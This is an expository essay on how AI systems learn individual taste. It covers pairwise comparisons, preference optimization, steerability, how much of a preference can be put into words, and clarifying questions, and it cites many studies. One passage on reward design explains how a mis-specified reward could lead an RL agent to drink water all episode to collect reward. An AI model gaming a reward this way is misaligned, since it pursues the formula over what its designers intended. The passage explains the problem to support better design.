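Agreement between people is a slightly odd goal for learning one person's taste, because pooled judgments can look stable while individuals differ. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 pairs of answers from six models that both crowdworkers and experts had judged. The two groups preferred opposite answers in 29.8% of the pairs, but their judgments ranked the six models in the same order.

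### Which pair should come next?

A system can save people a lot of time by choosing its pairs well. Suppose it has narrowed the advertiser's taste down to two equally likely possibilities: either the table matters most or the light does. It could show a fully visible table in dull light next to a half-hidden table in lovely light. If the table matters most, the advertiser will choose the visible table 90% of the time, and if the light matters most, 10% of the time. Their choice will therefore probably identify which matters most. Showing a picture next to its mirror image would not help, because the advertiser doesn't care which way round the picture is.

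Before the advertiser answers, the system gives each option in both pairs a 50% chance of being chosen. If it picked pairs by how uncertain the answer was, it couldn't tell the useful pair from the useless one. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about two outputs of almost equal utility, where the answer stays unpredictable however many times the system asks. Its method therefore measures how uncertain the system is about the *probability* of each answer. That probability is 50% in the mirror example whatever the advertiser's taste, but it is either 90% or 10% in the table example, where asking helps the system find out which.

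Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, calculate how few comparisons are needed to rank n items if d numerical features describe each one. For breakfast pictures, the features might be brightness and how much of the table is visible. Each picture is then a point in d-dimensional space. They assume that the person has an ideal point in that space and always prefers the nearer of two pictures. Each choice therefore shows which side of the boundary halfway between the two pictures the ideal point is on. After a number of choices, the ideal point must be in a small region, and most new boundaries miss that region. The system can infer the person's choice for those pairs and ask only about the rest.

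On average, the number of comparisons the method needs grows in proportion to d log n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of items. For 1,000 pictures there are 499,500 pairs, and ordinary sorting would take up to about 10,000 comparisons. If five features determine the ranking, about 90 perfectly informative answers could identify it, and the method needs a modest multiple of that. A system that picked pairs at random would have to ask about almost all 499,500 to be sure of the exact ranking.

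This result rests on demanding assumptions: the system must have the position of every picture in the space, the list must include the right features, and the person must never make a mistake. A version that tolerates some errors needs only about d log² n comparisons to get a ranking that is probably close to correct. The number of comparisons in the original result is also an average, and some arrangements of items need at least n − 1. Real taste may not fit the model of a single ideal point.

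The contrast with random pairs is also smaller if a close approximation of the full ranking is enough. Zhao and colleagues used an AI model's judgments to test how many of the 1,225 pairs of paintings in a category they needed to rank the paintings. A random half of the pairs gave a ranking that correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all of them.

Careful choice of pairs can help even without features. In one case that *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) analyses, it cuts the comparisons needed from roughly n³ to roughly n². (Numbers above the total count of pairs arise because people make mistakes, so the system must repeat its questions.)

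### Searching for a design

Many design tools allow too many possible results to list and rank. Li and colleagues note that ten settings for a photograph, such as brightness and contrast, with ten levels each, make ten billion combinations. Preferential Bayesian optimization searches such a space using only a person's choices. The tool shows a few versions, and the person picks one. The tool then updates its estimate of the utility of every combination, assuming that similar settings have similar utility. To choose what to show next, it balances combinations with high estimated utility against ones it has little information about.

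To strike this balance, González and colleagues recommend that the program randomly draw one possible version of the person's taste that fits their choices so far, and offer whatever would be best under that version. At first the draws differ widely, so the person sees varied options. As they make more choices, the draws become more alike and the options settle around a favourite.

*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) turned this into a tool that replaces a set of sliders with a grid of pictures. Each grid covers a two-dimensional slice of the possible settings, and the user clicks the best picture. In a small study, novices improved photographs with it. Li and colleagues built on this design by starting the tool with data from earlier users who had wanted a similar look, such as "warm". People were satisfied after 5.86 rounds on average, compared with 9.54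 without that data.

People can also use the method to refine what a prompt produced. Rajagopalan and colleagues had people steer an image generator towards a target picture. They started from a picture that resembled the target but that further prompting couldn't easily bring closer. In each of up to 50 rounds, the system showed four pictures and people selected the closest. The final pictures were closer to the targets than those from several automatic methods. In one of these, a standard measure of image similarity made the choices, and people's final pictures scored higher even on that measure (0.936 against 0.925).

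But 50 rounds of four pictures means looking at 200 pictures. These people also had a definite target, which makes it much easier to judge which picture is closer. The advertiser may have no particular picture in mind.

### Does finer feedback beat a bare choice?

If one click conveys so little, it seems natural to ask raters for more each time. Someone who has just read two long answers already has opinions about them, and recording those opinions might take little extra effort.

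In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked in two answers, give reasons and then choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair on average, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for just choosing the better answer. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before.

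When people judged the results, the model trained this way had an Elo score of 1634, compared with 1465 for the one trained on bare choices. (Elo, a rating system from chess, uses a rescaled Bradley–Terry formula.) On the usual scale, a model with that lead wins about 73% of the time. An extra 9% of bare choices would probably not close the gap. The estimate is rough because it rests on 263 comparisons, and the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. The experiment also used a small model, and some of the gain may come from the rewriting rather than from the extra information.

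More detailed feedback led to worse predictions in a study of image generators. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model directly on people's overall satisfaction scores for about 5,000 images. They trained others in two stages, first to predict up to twelve attributes, such as whether an image was distorted or photorealistic, and then to combine these into an overall score. The simpler model predicted people's satisfaction better from the same number of images. Its advantage was larger for a fixed budget, assuming each attribute costs as much to collect as an overall score.

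However, the attribute scores in this study came from AI models rather than people. The result may show only that those models judged the attributes badly, or that the list left out what people cared about. A follow-up supports the second explanation. Collins and colleagues made up a standard for good images that depended on three attributes. The two-stage model did better than the simple one when it trained on those three, and much worse when it trained on other attributes.

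The time needed also varies with the question. When people judged pairs of images, they took an average of 53 seconds to give an overall preference and 56 seconds to decide which image was more distorted. Deciding which was funnier took 13 seconds, but nearly everyone answered that they were unsure. Judging all eight attributes of image quality would have taken about three and a half times as long as giving an overall preference.

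The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but they suggest that it matters who picks the attributes. The annotators who highlighted passages marked whatever bothered them, whereas people given a fixed list may have to rate things they have no opinion about. For the breakfast picture, asking "Which part would you change?" is probably better than handing someone a form with twelve boxes.

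Asking for reasons could also distort the choice, if people favour whatever is easiest to justify. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* guards against this by locking in each listener's overall choice before showing them questions about six specific qualities. Another approach is to ask only for a choice, but make it easier. Shi describes an interface that breaks two long answers into separate claims and links the matching ones, so that people can see the differences before they choose.

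### What a comparison can't reveal

A single choice doesn't show why a person preferred an output. Many choices between varied pictures can separate the possible reasons, but only for features that the system tracks.

A comparison also doesn't show how strongly the person preferred the winner. The Bradley–Terry formula turns choices into utility differences, but these measure only how reliably someone picks one output over another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two corrections to a chatbot's answers, one that fixes an obvious spelling mistake and one that removes dangerous medical advice. People would choose the corrected answer almost every time in both cases, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally large.

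This is harmless if the advertiser wants only the best of several pictures. It matters when improving one output makes another worse, which routinely happens when developers train a model. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only the winners of comparisons can always find the model someone would most prefer. In their example, one model is better on two of three prompts by 0.2 each, and the other is better on the third by 100 because it avoids a medical error, so counting wins favours the wrong model.

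Their remedy is to ask how much money an improvement would be worth. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five people, who reported that each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. That is a reasonable sign that the amounts contain real information about how strong preferences are, although a model trained on amounts should have an advantage at predicting them. The five people also didn't have to pay, so their answers may differ from what they would really spend.

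A comparison also can't show whether the person wanted either output. If the advertiser sees two pictures with a cloth over the table, they can pick the one with nicer light, and the system will record a win for a picture they would never use. The formula contains only differences, so it gives the same result for two excellent pictures as for two terrible ones with the same gap between them.

Extra buttons can help with this. Listeners in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* could answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad". An ordinary "equal" button is less useful because people may choose neither option when both are good, mediocre or bad (*Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences*, 2023). Developers often throw such answers away anyway. Bansal and colleagues removed every tie before training their reward model on comparisons because the standard method can't learn from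 ties.

Even a few ratings can supply what comparisons leave out. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to rank the paintings, then used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to map the ranking onto a five-point scale. The advertiser could similarly mark a few pictures as good enough to print or not. The system could then estimate where in its ranking the usable pictures begin, and whether it has made any yet.

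## How much of what people want can they put into words?

Even after hundreds of comparisons, a system can only infer why the advertiser prefers some breakfast pictures to others. The advertiser could explain why directly, as far as they are able. The articulable part of a preference is what someone can state as criteria another reader can apply, such as "the whole table must be visible". The tacit part shows in people's choices, but they can't state it as criteria. For example, the advertiser might keep picking kitchens that feel lived-in without being able to say what makes a kitchen feel that way.

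When people can articulate what they want, few methods of conveying it work better than words. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a language model to write a toast for Taylor. The request leaves out that Taylor is the user's best friend, is retiring and plays golf. One longer sentence can add these facts and ask for some humour and a length of about five minutes. Suppose that one in 20 of the toasts the model might have written is for a retirement, and one in 50 of those mentions golf. The words "retirement" and "golf" then rule out 999 toasts in every 1,000, which amounts to about 10 bits of information. A user who could only compare toasts could not express a preference for golf until one of the toasts mentioned it.

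### The gulf of envisioning

To write that longer sentence, the user has to realize that the model needs it. Software designers traditionally worry about two gulfs between people and programs. The gulf of execution is the distance between what someone intends and the actions a program offers through controls such as menus and buttons. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of working out what the program has done. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because people can type what they intend. But people then have to form an intention precise enough to type, without a menu to show them the possibilities. The remaining distance, from a first intention to a good prompt, is the gulf of envisioning.

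Subramonyam and colleagues divide it into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing what the model can do. The advertiser might never ask for the same table in six kitchens, because it doesn't occur to them that the model could do it. The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request, such as whether it helps to name a type of camera lens. The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect from the output, or how to judge whether it meets the goal. If the light looks flat, the advertiser may not know whether the prompt or the model caused it.

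With ordinary software, people can often picture a result before they produce it. Someone planning a long heading for a document can imagine how it will look, decide that it takes up too much space and shorten it before typing it. Predicting what a prompt will produce is much harder, particularly when the same prompt can produce a different output each time.

These three gaps come from theory, but Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, saw similar difficulties when they watched eight people use an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, to work out the cost of restocking a food warehouse. All eight often used language models, and six used spreadsheets every day. Even so, three had trouble turning their goals into instructions and typed broad requests that left out necessary assumptions and constraints, so the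 agent had to choose those itself. Five hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict what else would change. All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" because they weren't sure what to check or what else they could have tried.

The researchers then built an agent that pauses whenever it changes the data or makes a decision that affects later steps. The user can see the formula, ask about it and correct just that step. In a test with 16 people, users caught errors that the researchers think would have gone unnoticed in a finished spreadsheet.

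Both studies were small, and taste probably played little part in either. Still, they show that people can leave out requirements they could have put into words. For example, a user might correct a result by asking for growth percentages to three decimal places. That is easy to say, but few people would think of it before seeing a column of percentages.

### Can people steer a model to a picture they can see?

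When the advertiser doesn't get the picture they want, perhaps the model couldn't make it, or perhaps they couldn't get the model to make it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two possibilities:

total shortfall = producibility gap + steerability gap

The producibility gap is the difference in utility between the best output imaginable and the best one the model can make. The steerability gap is the difference in utility between the model's best output and the one the person gets. If those three outputs have utilities of 1, 0.95 and 0.6 for the advertiser, the producibility gap is 0.05 and the steerability gap is 0.35. A better image generator would hardly help the advertiser unless it was also easier to steer.

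To measure steerability alone, the researchers showed people a picture made by a model and asked them to reproduce it with the same model, which they knew could make it. People had five attempts, and saw the result of each prompt before writing the next. Other people then judged how close they came. The experiment covered ten image generators, 277 people and 554 pictures.

The judges called 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They would have been very satisfied with only 10% and very unsatisfied with 27%. Practice helped little. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

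People's best attempts were better than their first ones, but much of that improvement may have come from having more pictures to pick from rather than from learning to prompt. Vafa and colleagues had a language model write variations of each person's first prompt without seeing the goal or the first result. With the same number of attempts as the person, the model achieved 52% of the improvement that people did. With 20 attempts, it achieved 87%.

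Bad descriptions were only part of the problem. The researchers also asked judges whether each person's first prompt better described the goal or the picture the model made from that prompt. The judges chose the goal in 54% of cases. So the prompts often contained information that the model didn't use, and a more articulate person might not have done much better.

These image generators date from about 2022 to 2024, and newer ones follow prompts more closely, so the 60% is probably out of date. The test was also stricter than everyday use, because the advertiser would be happy with many different pictures. But it was easier in another way, because the people in the experiment had the goal in front of them and the advertiser doesn't.

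A smaller experiment with five language models had similar results. People tried to get a model to rewrite a news headline in the style of a goal headline, and judges were very satisfied with 17% of the rewrites. But the rules forbade people from using any word that appeared only in the goal headline, whereas someone who wants a particular word in a headline can normally just type it.

Vafa and colleagues then tried replacing most of the words with choices. People wrote one prompt as before. After that, the system showed them two variations of their picture, and they picked one or kept what they had. In the simplest version, the system made its variations by adding random changes to the numbers from which the model builds a picture. In another version, it learned how large the changes should be at each stage by practising with a program that always picked the picture most like the goal. The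 researchers compared both versions with rewriting the prompt, in an experiment with 500 people. They used ordinary pictures and also abstract tile patterns, which are harder to describe:

| How people steered | Ordinary pictures: average gain | Ordinary pictures: ended closer | Tile patterns: average gain | Tile patterns: ended closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
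| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing among learned variations | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

The gains are increases in an automatic similarity score from the first picture to the last. Learned variations produced more than twice the gain of rewriting, even though a choice among three pictures conveys at most 1.6 bits. A rewritten prompt contains far more information, but the model apparently could use little of it to produce a closer picture. The experiment used only Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old and small image generator. A newer model might well make rewriting more competitive.

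### Pointing, drawing and showing

People can also steer a model without words by moving things around, sketching or supplying a reference image. In Adobe Design's *You can't describe your way to great design*, a designer with fifteen years' experience at Adobe argues that professionals need to work directly on a picture. They might lay a texture over a portrait to see whether it adds grit, then remove the colour from one layer to check the contrast. Each experiment takes under a second on a canvas, but by the time someone has described it in a prompt and waited for the result, they have lost the impulse. The article is an opinion piece from a company that sells tools for this kind of work, but its point about speed is plausible.

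Direct manipulation is particularly good for anything spatial. Suppose the advertiser wants to move the table to one square of a 16 by 16 grid laid over the picture. Specifying one of the 256 squares takes 8 bits. The words "in the lower left" narrow the position to a quarter of the picture, which conveys 2 bits. Dragging the table to the intended square conveys all 8, and takes about a second and a half at the 5 to 6 bits per second that people achieved with a mouse in the pointing task described earlier.

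A rough sketch can set the positions of several objects at once, and people don't need to draw well to put the table in front of the window. A rectangle labelled "table" doesn't show that the table should be oak or that the mood should be cheerful, but words can add those details, so the two work well together.

Reference images are most useful for qualities that people recognize but can't name. If the advertiser has a photograph with the right light, they can supply it without knowing that photographers would call the light diffuse. But the photograph might also contain a marble table, a sleeping dog and a view of the sea, with nothing to indicate which of these the advertiser wants. The advertiser can specify this in a few words, such as "copy only the light".

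Pictures are also a poor way to show what should be left out. A photograph of a bare table doesn't show whether the advertiser objects to tablecloths or happened to choose a picture without one. The words "no tablecloths" make the objection clear and can apply to every picture in the catalogue. Vafa and colleagues say their test could also measure how well people steer a model by editing images or using other controls, but they tried only prompts and suggested pictures.

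### Do people choose what they say they like?

People can also describe their taste in general, without referring to a particular output. Chatbots often have a settings page where a user might write that they value accuracy and dislike waffle. Such a description can be sincere and still predict the person's choices poorly.

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 readers. The readers first answered 34 survey questions, including why they read, which genres they enjoy and how much they care about surprising plots and rich language. They then chose one from each of 100 pairs of literary extracts of about 150 words. A language model given a reader's survey answers predicted 61% of their choices, where random guessing would get 50%. A model trained on 90 of the reader's choices predicted 76% of the rest.

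That 76% is too high, because the researchers tested the model after each of ten passes through the training data and reported the best result. Each test contained at most ten choices, so luck could easily move a score by 15 percentage points. A simpler statistical model, whose score was not picked this way, learned from the same 90 choices and scored about 62%, hardly better than the survey. In another test, a language model wrote a description of each reader's taste from their 90 choices, and predictions from that description were right 61% of the time. The study is good evidence that survey answers reveal only a little about what readers will choose, but much weaker evidence that their past choices reveal a lot more.

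The survey also gave readers little chance to describe their taste. Liking crime novels may have no bearing on someone's choice between a poem and a page of historical fiction. If the readers had described the kind of prose they like, their answers might have predicted their choices better.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares general descriptions with specific ones. The data come from 1,396 people who rated how important seven qualities, such as being factual or creative, were to them in a chatbot's answers. They then talked to chatbots and rated 29,347 answers from 1 to 100, with up to four models answering the same question.

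The researchers first measured each quality by a feature of the text. For factual and informative answers, they counted numbers and names. People who gave a quality higher priority didn't reward its textual feature noticeably more. The average effect was 0.09 points on the 100-point scale, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers then measured the qualities by how other people perceived each model. On this measure, people who cared more about a quality did give higher ratings to models that others considered strong in it, but the effect was still small, at about 0.9 points, though reliable.

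So people's stated priorities had some meaning, but they were hard to translate into features of a text. The feature most strongly linked to ratings was length, which did not appear in the survey. An answer that was longer by a typical amount scored 5.6 points higher. People also saw longer answers as more factual and informative, so someone who says they value facts and then rewards length may not feel inconsistent.

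Specific requests were more informative. People who wrote in their comments that answers should be shorter gave length less weight in other conversations, including later ones, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more weight. The software that searched the comments missed most such requests, so the true link could be stronger than the measured one. But when Chen and colleagues tried to predict which answers people would prefer, no kind of personal information improved accuracy by more than 0.13 percentage points.

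For the advertiser, this suggests that "show the joints in the wood" will be more useful to a model than "I care about craftsmanship". The general statement may be true, but it doesn't specify which features of a picture will make the advertiser see craftsmanship in it.

### How much could anyone write down?

When people describe their taste, they may leave out things that they or someone else could have put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how much of people's taste could be written down at all. They had AI systems search for the criteria that best predicted people's verdicts, rather than asking people for their criteria.

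They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts and turned them into 42 prediction tasks. The texts come from coding, mathematics, law, academic peer review, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments, none of which were made for an experiment, are of three kinds: decisions by gatekeepers, such as which patents an examiner granted; selections by experts, such as which papers won prizes; and the combined reactions of a community, such as votes on Reddit.

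For each task, Spangher and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the verdict. The first used only automatic checks, such as whether a software change makes the tests pass. The second also used written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when it is read aloud, which a language model applied to each text. For the third, they trained a language model directly on the texts and verdicts, so that it could pick up patterns nobody had put into words.

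They scored each method by how often it ranked a preferred text above one that wasn't preferred, a measure known as AUC. Guessing scores 0.5, so only the part above 0.5 counts as prediction:

articulable share = (AUC with written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the trained model − 0.5)

For votes on Reddit stories, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model scored 0.792. Subtracting 0.5 from each score gives an articulable share of 0.165/0.292, or about 57%. Spangher and colleagues call the remaining 43% the articulability gap.

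The gap would be too large if the search had missed good criteria. To estimate how much it missed, they used capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If an ecologist tags and releases every fish they catch, and later catches contain almost no untagged fish, there are probably few left to find. Similarly, if almost every criterion in the latest round of the search has already turned up before, there are probably few new ones left. The estimate is

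value still to be found = G × μ / (1 − μ)

Here G is how much the latest round improved the predictions, and μ is the share of its proposals that were new. If a round raised the AUC by 0.006 and a quarter of its proposals were new, further searching should add about 0.002. This assumes that the search finds criteria roughly in order of value, but it could still miss a rare and very useful one.

For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, just below the estimated ceiling of 0.668. Better wording, stronger judges and other ways of combining the criteria didn't close the gap with the trained model either. The trained model's score could be too high if it relied on clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day a story was posted. After allowing for such clues, the researchers estimated the gap on this task at 34–43%.

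Written criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the trained model could predict in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These figures are for whole fields, and single tasks vary more. Surprisingly, written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes on Reddit, with criteria about misdirection among the strongest. Programs did much worse on humour because it is easier to describe a good twist than to write code that detects one.

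The articulability gap also depended on who was judging. Experts' lists of the best stories had no gap, compared with the 43% gap for votes by Reddit users. Across tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision. Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, meaning social norms that change too often for anyone to write down.

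When two people examined texts where the gap was large, they could often name what was good about them, such as clear writing, surprises and novelty. So the gap may partly depend on who applies the criteria. An editor who has read thousands of stories can apply a criterion like "This should be novel", but a language model that sees one story at a time may have trouble with it.

### What these percentages leave out

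The study measures what people in a field value in common. Spangher and colleagues treat each verdict as the sum of a part that programs can check, a part that written criteria can add, a shared part that only the trained model captures, and noise. Individual taste counts as noise, so one reader's love of stories about lighthouses, if no one else shares it, isn't included in the 57% or the 43%.

The advertiser's own taste could be easier or harder to articulate than these figures suggest. A personal dislike of tablecloths takes two words to express, while a feeling for when a kitchen looks lived-in might be almost impossible to describe. The AI systems that found the criteria had far more examples to learn from than anyone writing a prompt has, so most people would probably articulate less. But no expert wrote criteria for the study, and a good editor might have found some that the search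 missed.

### What happens when stated criteria take over?

Developers increasingly train models by having one language model score another's outputs against a list of written criteria. Spangher and colleagues worry that this loses whatever the list leaves out. They had language models write stories and answers, added some written by people, and ranked each set twice, once with the written criteria and once with the trained model. The text that the trained model ranked first placed above about 70% of the set under the criteria, while the text ranked first under the criteria placed above only about 60% in the trained model's ranking.

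The likely reason is that the trained model can detect most of what the criteria measure, so the texts it rates highly tend to meet them. The criteria don't measure other qualities the model detects, so a text can meet every criterion and still lack those qualities. For a prompt about a necromancer, the story that did better on the criteria was half dialogue, with perfect scores for escalation and payoff and zero for voice. The trained model gave a higher rating to a first-person story with no dialogue, whose scores on those three criteria were reversed.

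The difference between 70% and 60% is modest, and no people judged these rankings, so the trained model could be the one that is wrong. Cases where people had already made a choice provide better evidence. When the two methods disagreed about which story readers had voted for, the trained model was right 1.5 times as often as the criteria. For predicting which papers would be cited most, it was right 4.4 times as often. Spangher and colleagues didn't test whether training a generator on the criteria makes its writing worse, so that loss remains a prediction.

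The same thing could happen on a small scale if the advertiser asked for 50 breakfast pictures and had a model pick the one that best met a checklist. The chosen picture would have an oak table, morning light and no cloth, but it would feel lived-in only by luck.

### Mistakes in exact specifications

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers often write the reward function themselves, a formula that determines how much reward the agent gets in each situation. A person reading a checklist can interpret it sensibly, but the agent learns only from the reward, so any mistake in the formula becomes part of what it tries to do.

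In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experts to write a reward function for a simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should spend as much time as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so the experts had just four numbers to choose. But 53% of them wrote reward functions that failed to specify the task.

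These experts knew what they wanted and could have said it in a sentence. Their mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed by itself, although the agent adds up its rewards over time. For example, someone might reasonably give some reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent has to drink before it can eat. If that reward is nearly as large as the one for eating, the agent may collect more reward by standing at the water and drinking for the whole episode. A capable language model told to "eat as often as you can" would be less likely to do this, because its prior includes what people usually mean by such instructions.

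Experts often look for such mistakes by watching what the agent does and adjusting the numbers. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same in all eight publications on self-driving cars whose authors described their process. Trial and error can produce an agent that behaves well even though the formula is wrong. In the grid experiment, 68% of the experts ended up with numbers that worked less well with learning algorithms or settings other than the ones they had chosen.

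## Can a system find out more by asking questions?

Someone who writes a prompt or a reward function has to work out alone what it should cover. A system that asks questions can do some of that work. The advertiser might never think to mention the wood of the table, for example, but could answer "oak" at once. Questions take time to read and answer, though, and a system could ask thousands about a single picture, so it needs some way to choose which ones to ask.

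### What is a question worth?

A system could ask the advertiser about the food or about the wood of the table. For Pranav M R and colleagues, the better question is the one whose answer should improve the picture more. This expected improvement is the question's value of information:

V = Σ P(a) × (best expected utility after answer a) − (best expected utility now)

Here a is a possible answer, P(a) is its probability, and Σ means the sum over all possible answers. "Best" means the system makes whichever picture has the highest expected utility, given the information it has at that point.

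Suppose the request mentions morning light and a furniture catalogue. The advertiser's weights are 0.9 for the right wood, 0.5 for the light and 0.1 for the right food. The wood is equally likely to be oak or pine, and the food is equally likely to be pancakes, toast, porridge or eggs. If the system asks nothing, it gets the wood right half the time and the food a quarter of the time, so its expected utility is (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25) / 1.5, or 0.65.

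| Question | Chance of right wood | Chance of right food | Expected utility | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 0.65 | |
| Which wood? | 100% | 25% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Which food? | 50% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The answer about food conveys 2 bits and the answer about wood only 1, but bits don't measure how much the advertiser cares about each, and the question about wood is worth six times as much to them. If the cookbook editor's weights for wood and food are reversed, the food question is worth 0.45 to them and the wood question 0.03.

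An answer can't have negative value, because the system could ignore it and make the same picture as before. But answering a question takes effort. If that effort is as bad for the advertiser as losing 0.1 of utility, the system should ask about the wood and guess the food.

*Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that starts with a probability distribution over the utilities a person might have, perhaps learned from similar people. The program asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and repeats. It stops when the expected loss of utility from making a recommendation right away is below a set threshold.

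Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, calls this strategy myopic because it looks only one question ahead. By that measure, "What is the picture for?" might have no value if the answer wouldn't change the system's guess about the wood or the food. But the system would learn which of them to ask about next. It could ask about both if those were the only open details, but if there were twenty and the user would answer only three questions, finding out the purpose first could help a lot. Boutilier therefore treats the whole series of questions as one decision problem, which is more accurate but much harder to compute.

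An exact calculation is impossible for requests in ordinary language, because nobody can list everything a person might want. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) approximates it with language models. One model writes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, the system simulates the user's answer under different guesses, updates the scores and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the downside of asking.

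They tested this on planning household tasks to suit someone's preferences. The system satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked only about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked. The users were language models, so the test shows that the calculation picks useful questions, but it doesn't show how people would react to them.

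### When is it better to guess?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a question-answering task in which the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Asking first often had no advantage in that task, because correcting a wrong guess can take no more effort than answering a question. In the breakfast picture, if the system draws an oak table without asking, it is right half the time and the advertiser types nothing. When it is wrong, the advertiser types "pine", as they would have if asked.

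This works for pictures because a model can make one quickly and the advertiser will notice the wrong wood, so a system that rarely asks questions isn't necessarily bad. The approach works less well if a system is ordering a real table, or writing a long report in which a wrong assumption is hard to spot.

A simpler way to decide whether to ask is to check if several models give different answers to the same request. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) groups the models' answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. High entropy suggests that something is missing from the request. The method then picks the question whose simulated answer reduces the entropy most, and uses the results to train a single model.

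Entropy has the same weakness as bits in the breakfast example, because the models' outputs might differ on something the user doesn't care about. The outputs might also match only because the models share a default. The four image generators all drew a white couple at the wedding, so comparing their images would not have shown that there was anything to ask. Yang and colleagues partly guard against this by using another model to judge whether the request lacks something essential.

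### Do people convey more by answering questions?

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li and colleagues tested whether a model learns more about people from questioning them than from prompts or labelled examples. They call their approach generative active task elicitation, because a language model generates the questions and adapts them to earlier answers. They instructed the model to ask something informative and easy to answer, but it didn't calculate the value of information.

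The 388 participants each spent five minutes on one method in one of three domains. Depending on the domain, the model had to predict which of 16 articles a person would like, whether they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in each of 28 situations, or which of 54 email addresses they would consider valid.

Some people wrote a paragraph about their preferences, as they would in a prompt. For the articles, others labelled real examples as ones they would or wouldn't like. The rest answered the model's open-ended or yes/no questions, or judged examples it made up. Li and colleagues then measured how much probability the model gave to each person's real answers, and scored methods higher if they improved its predictions quickly.

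Open-ended questions beat both prompts and labelled examples on the task about articles, beat prompts on the one about email addresses, and did about as well as prompts on the one about stealing bread. People generally found interacting with the model less mentally demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to label examples or answer yes or no.

An example in the study suggests why questions help. Someone writes that they like science articles and dislike finance. When the model asks about their hobbies, they mention that they play tennis and read a lot about it. They could easily have put that in the prompt, but they were thinking about science.

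Only 20 to 30 people used each method in each domain. For email addresses, only the made-up examples were clearly better than predicting with no information about the person. The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is very old by now. A current model would probably ask better questions, but it would also make better use of a prompt, so the gap could have grown or shrunk.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested longer interviews with a newer model. People described a feed of posts they would like to see on the social network Bluesky. Some then answered a model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and what makes a good post. The others wrote a second description, with written advice to consider the same things. The system built one feed from each person's first description and another from their interview or second description.

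In an early study, 102 people chose between pairs of posts from their two feeds. The interview feeds ranked the posts as the person did in 61% of pairs, compared with 51% for feeds from the second descriptions and 48% for those from the first. The pairs contained only posts that one of the feeds had already selected, so scores near 50% don't mean the written descriptions were useless. When people compared whole feeds, though, 40% of those interviewed preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred the one from their first description.

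The researchers improved the interview and ran a larger study with 400 people. This time 48% of those interviewed preferred the interview feed, 29% preferred the feed they had described by themselves and 23% had no preference. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and 50% of those in the others. Writing a second description made little difference, so advice about what to consider doesn't seem to be a good substitute for specific questions. For example, one person had asked for news about "my community" and specified northeast Ohio only when the model asked where that was.

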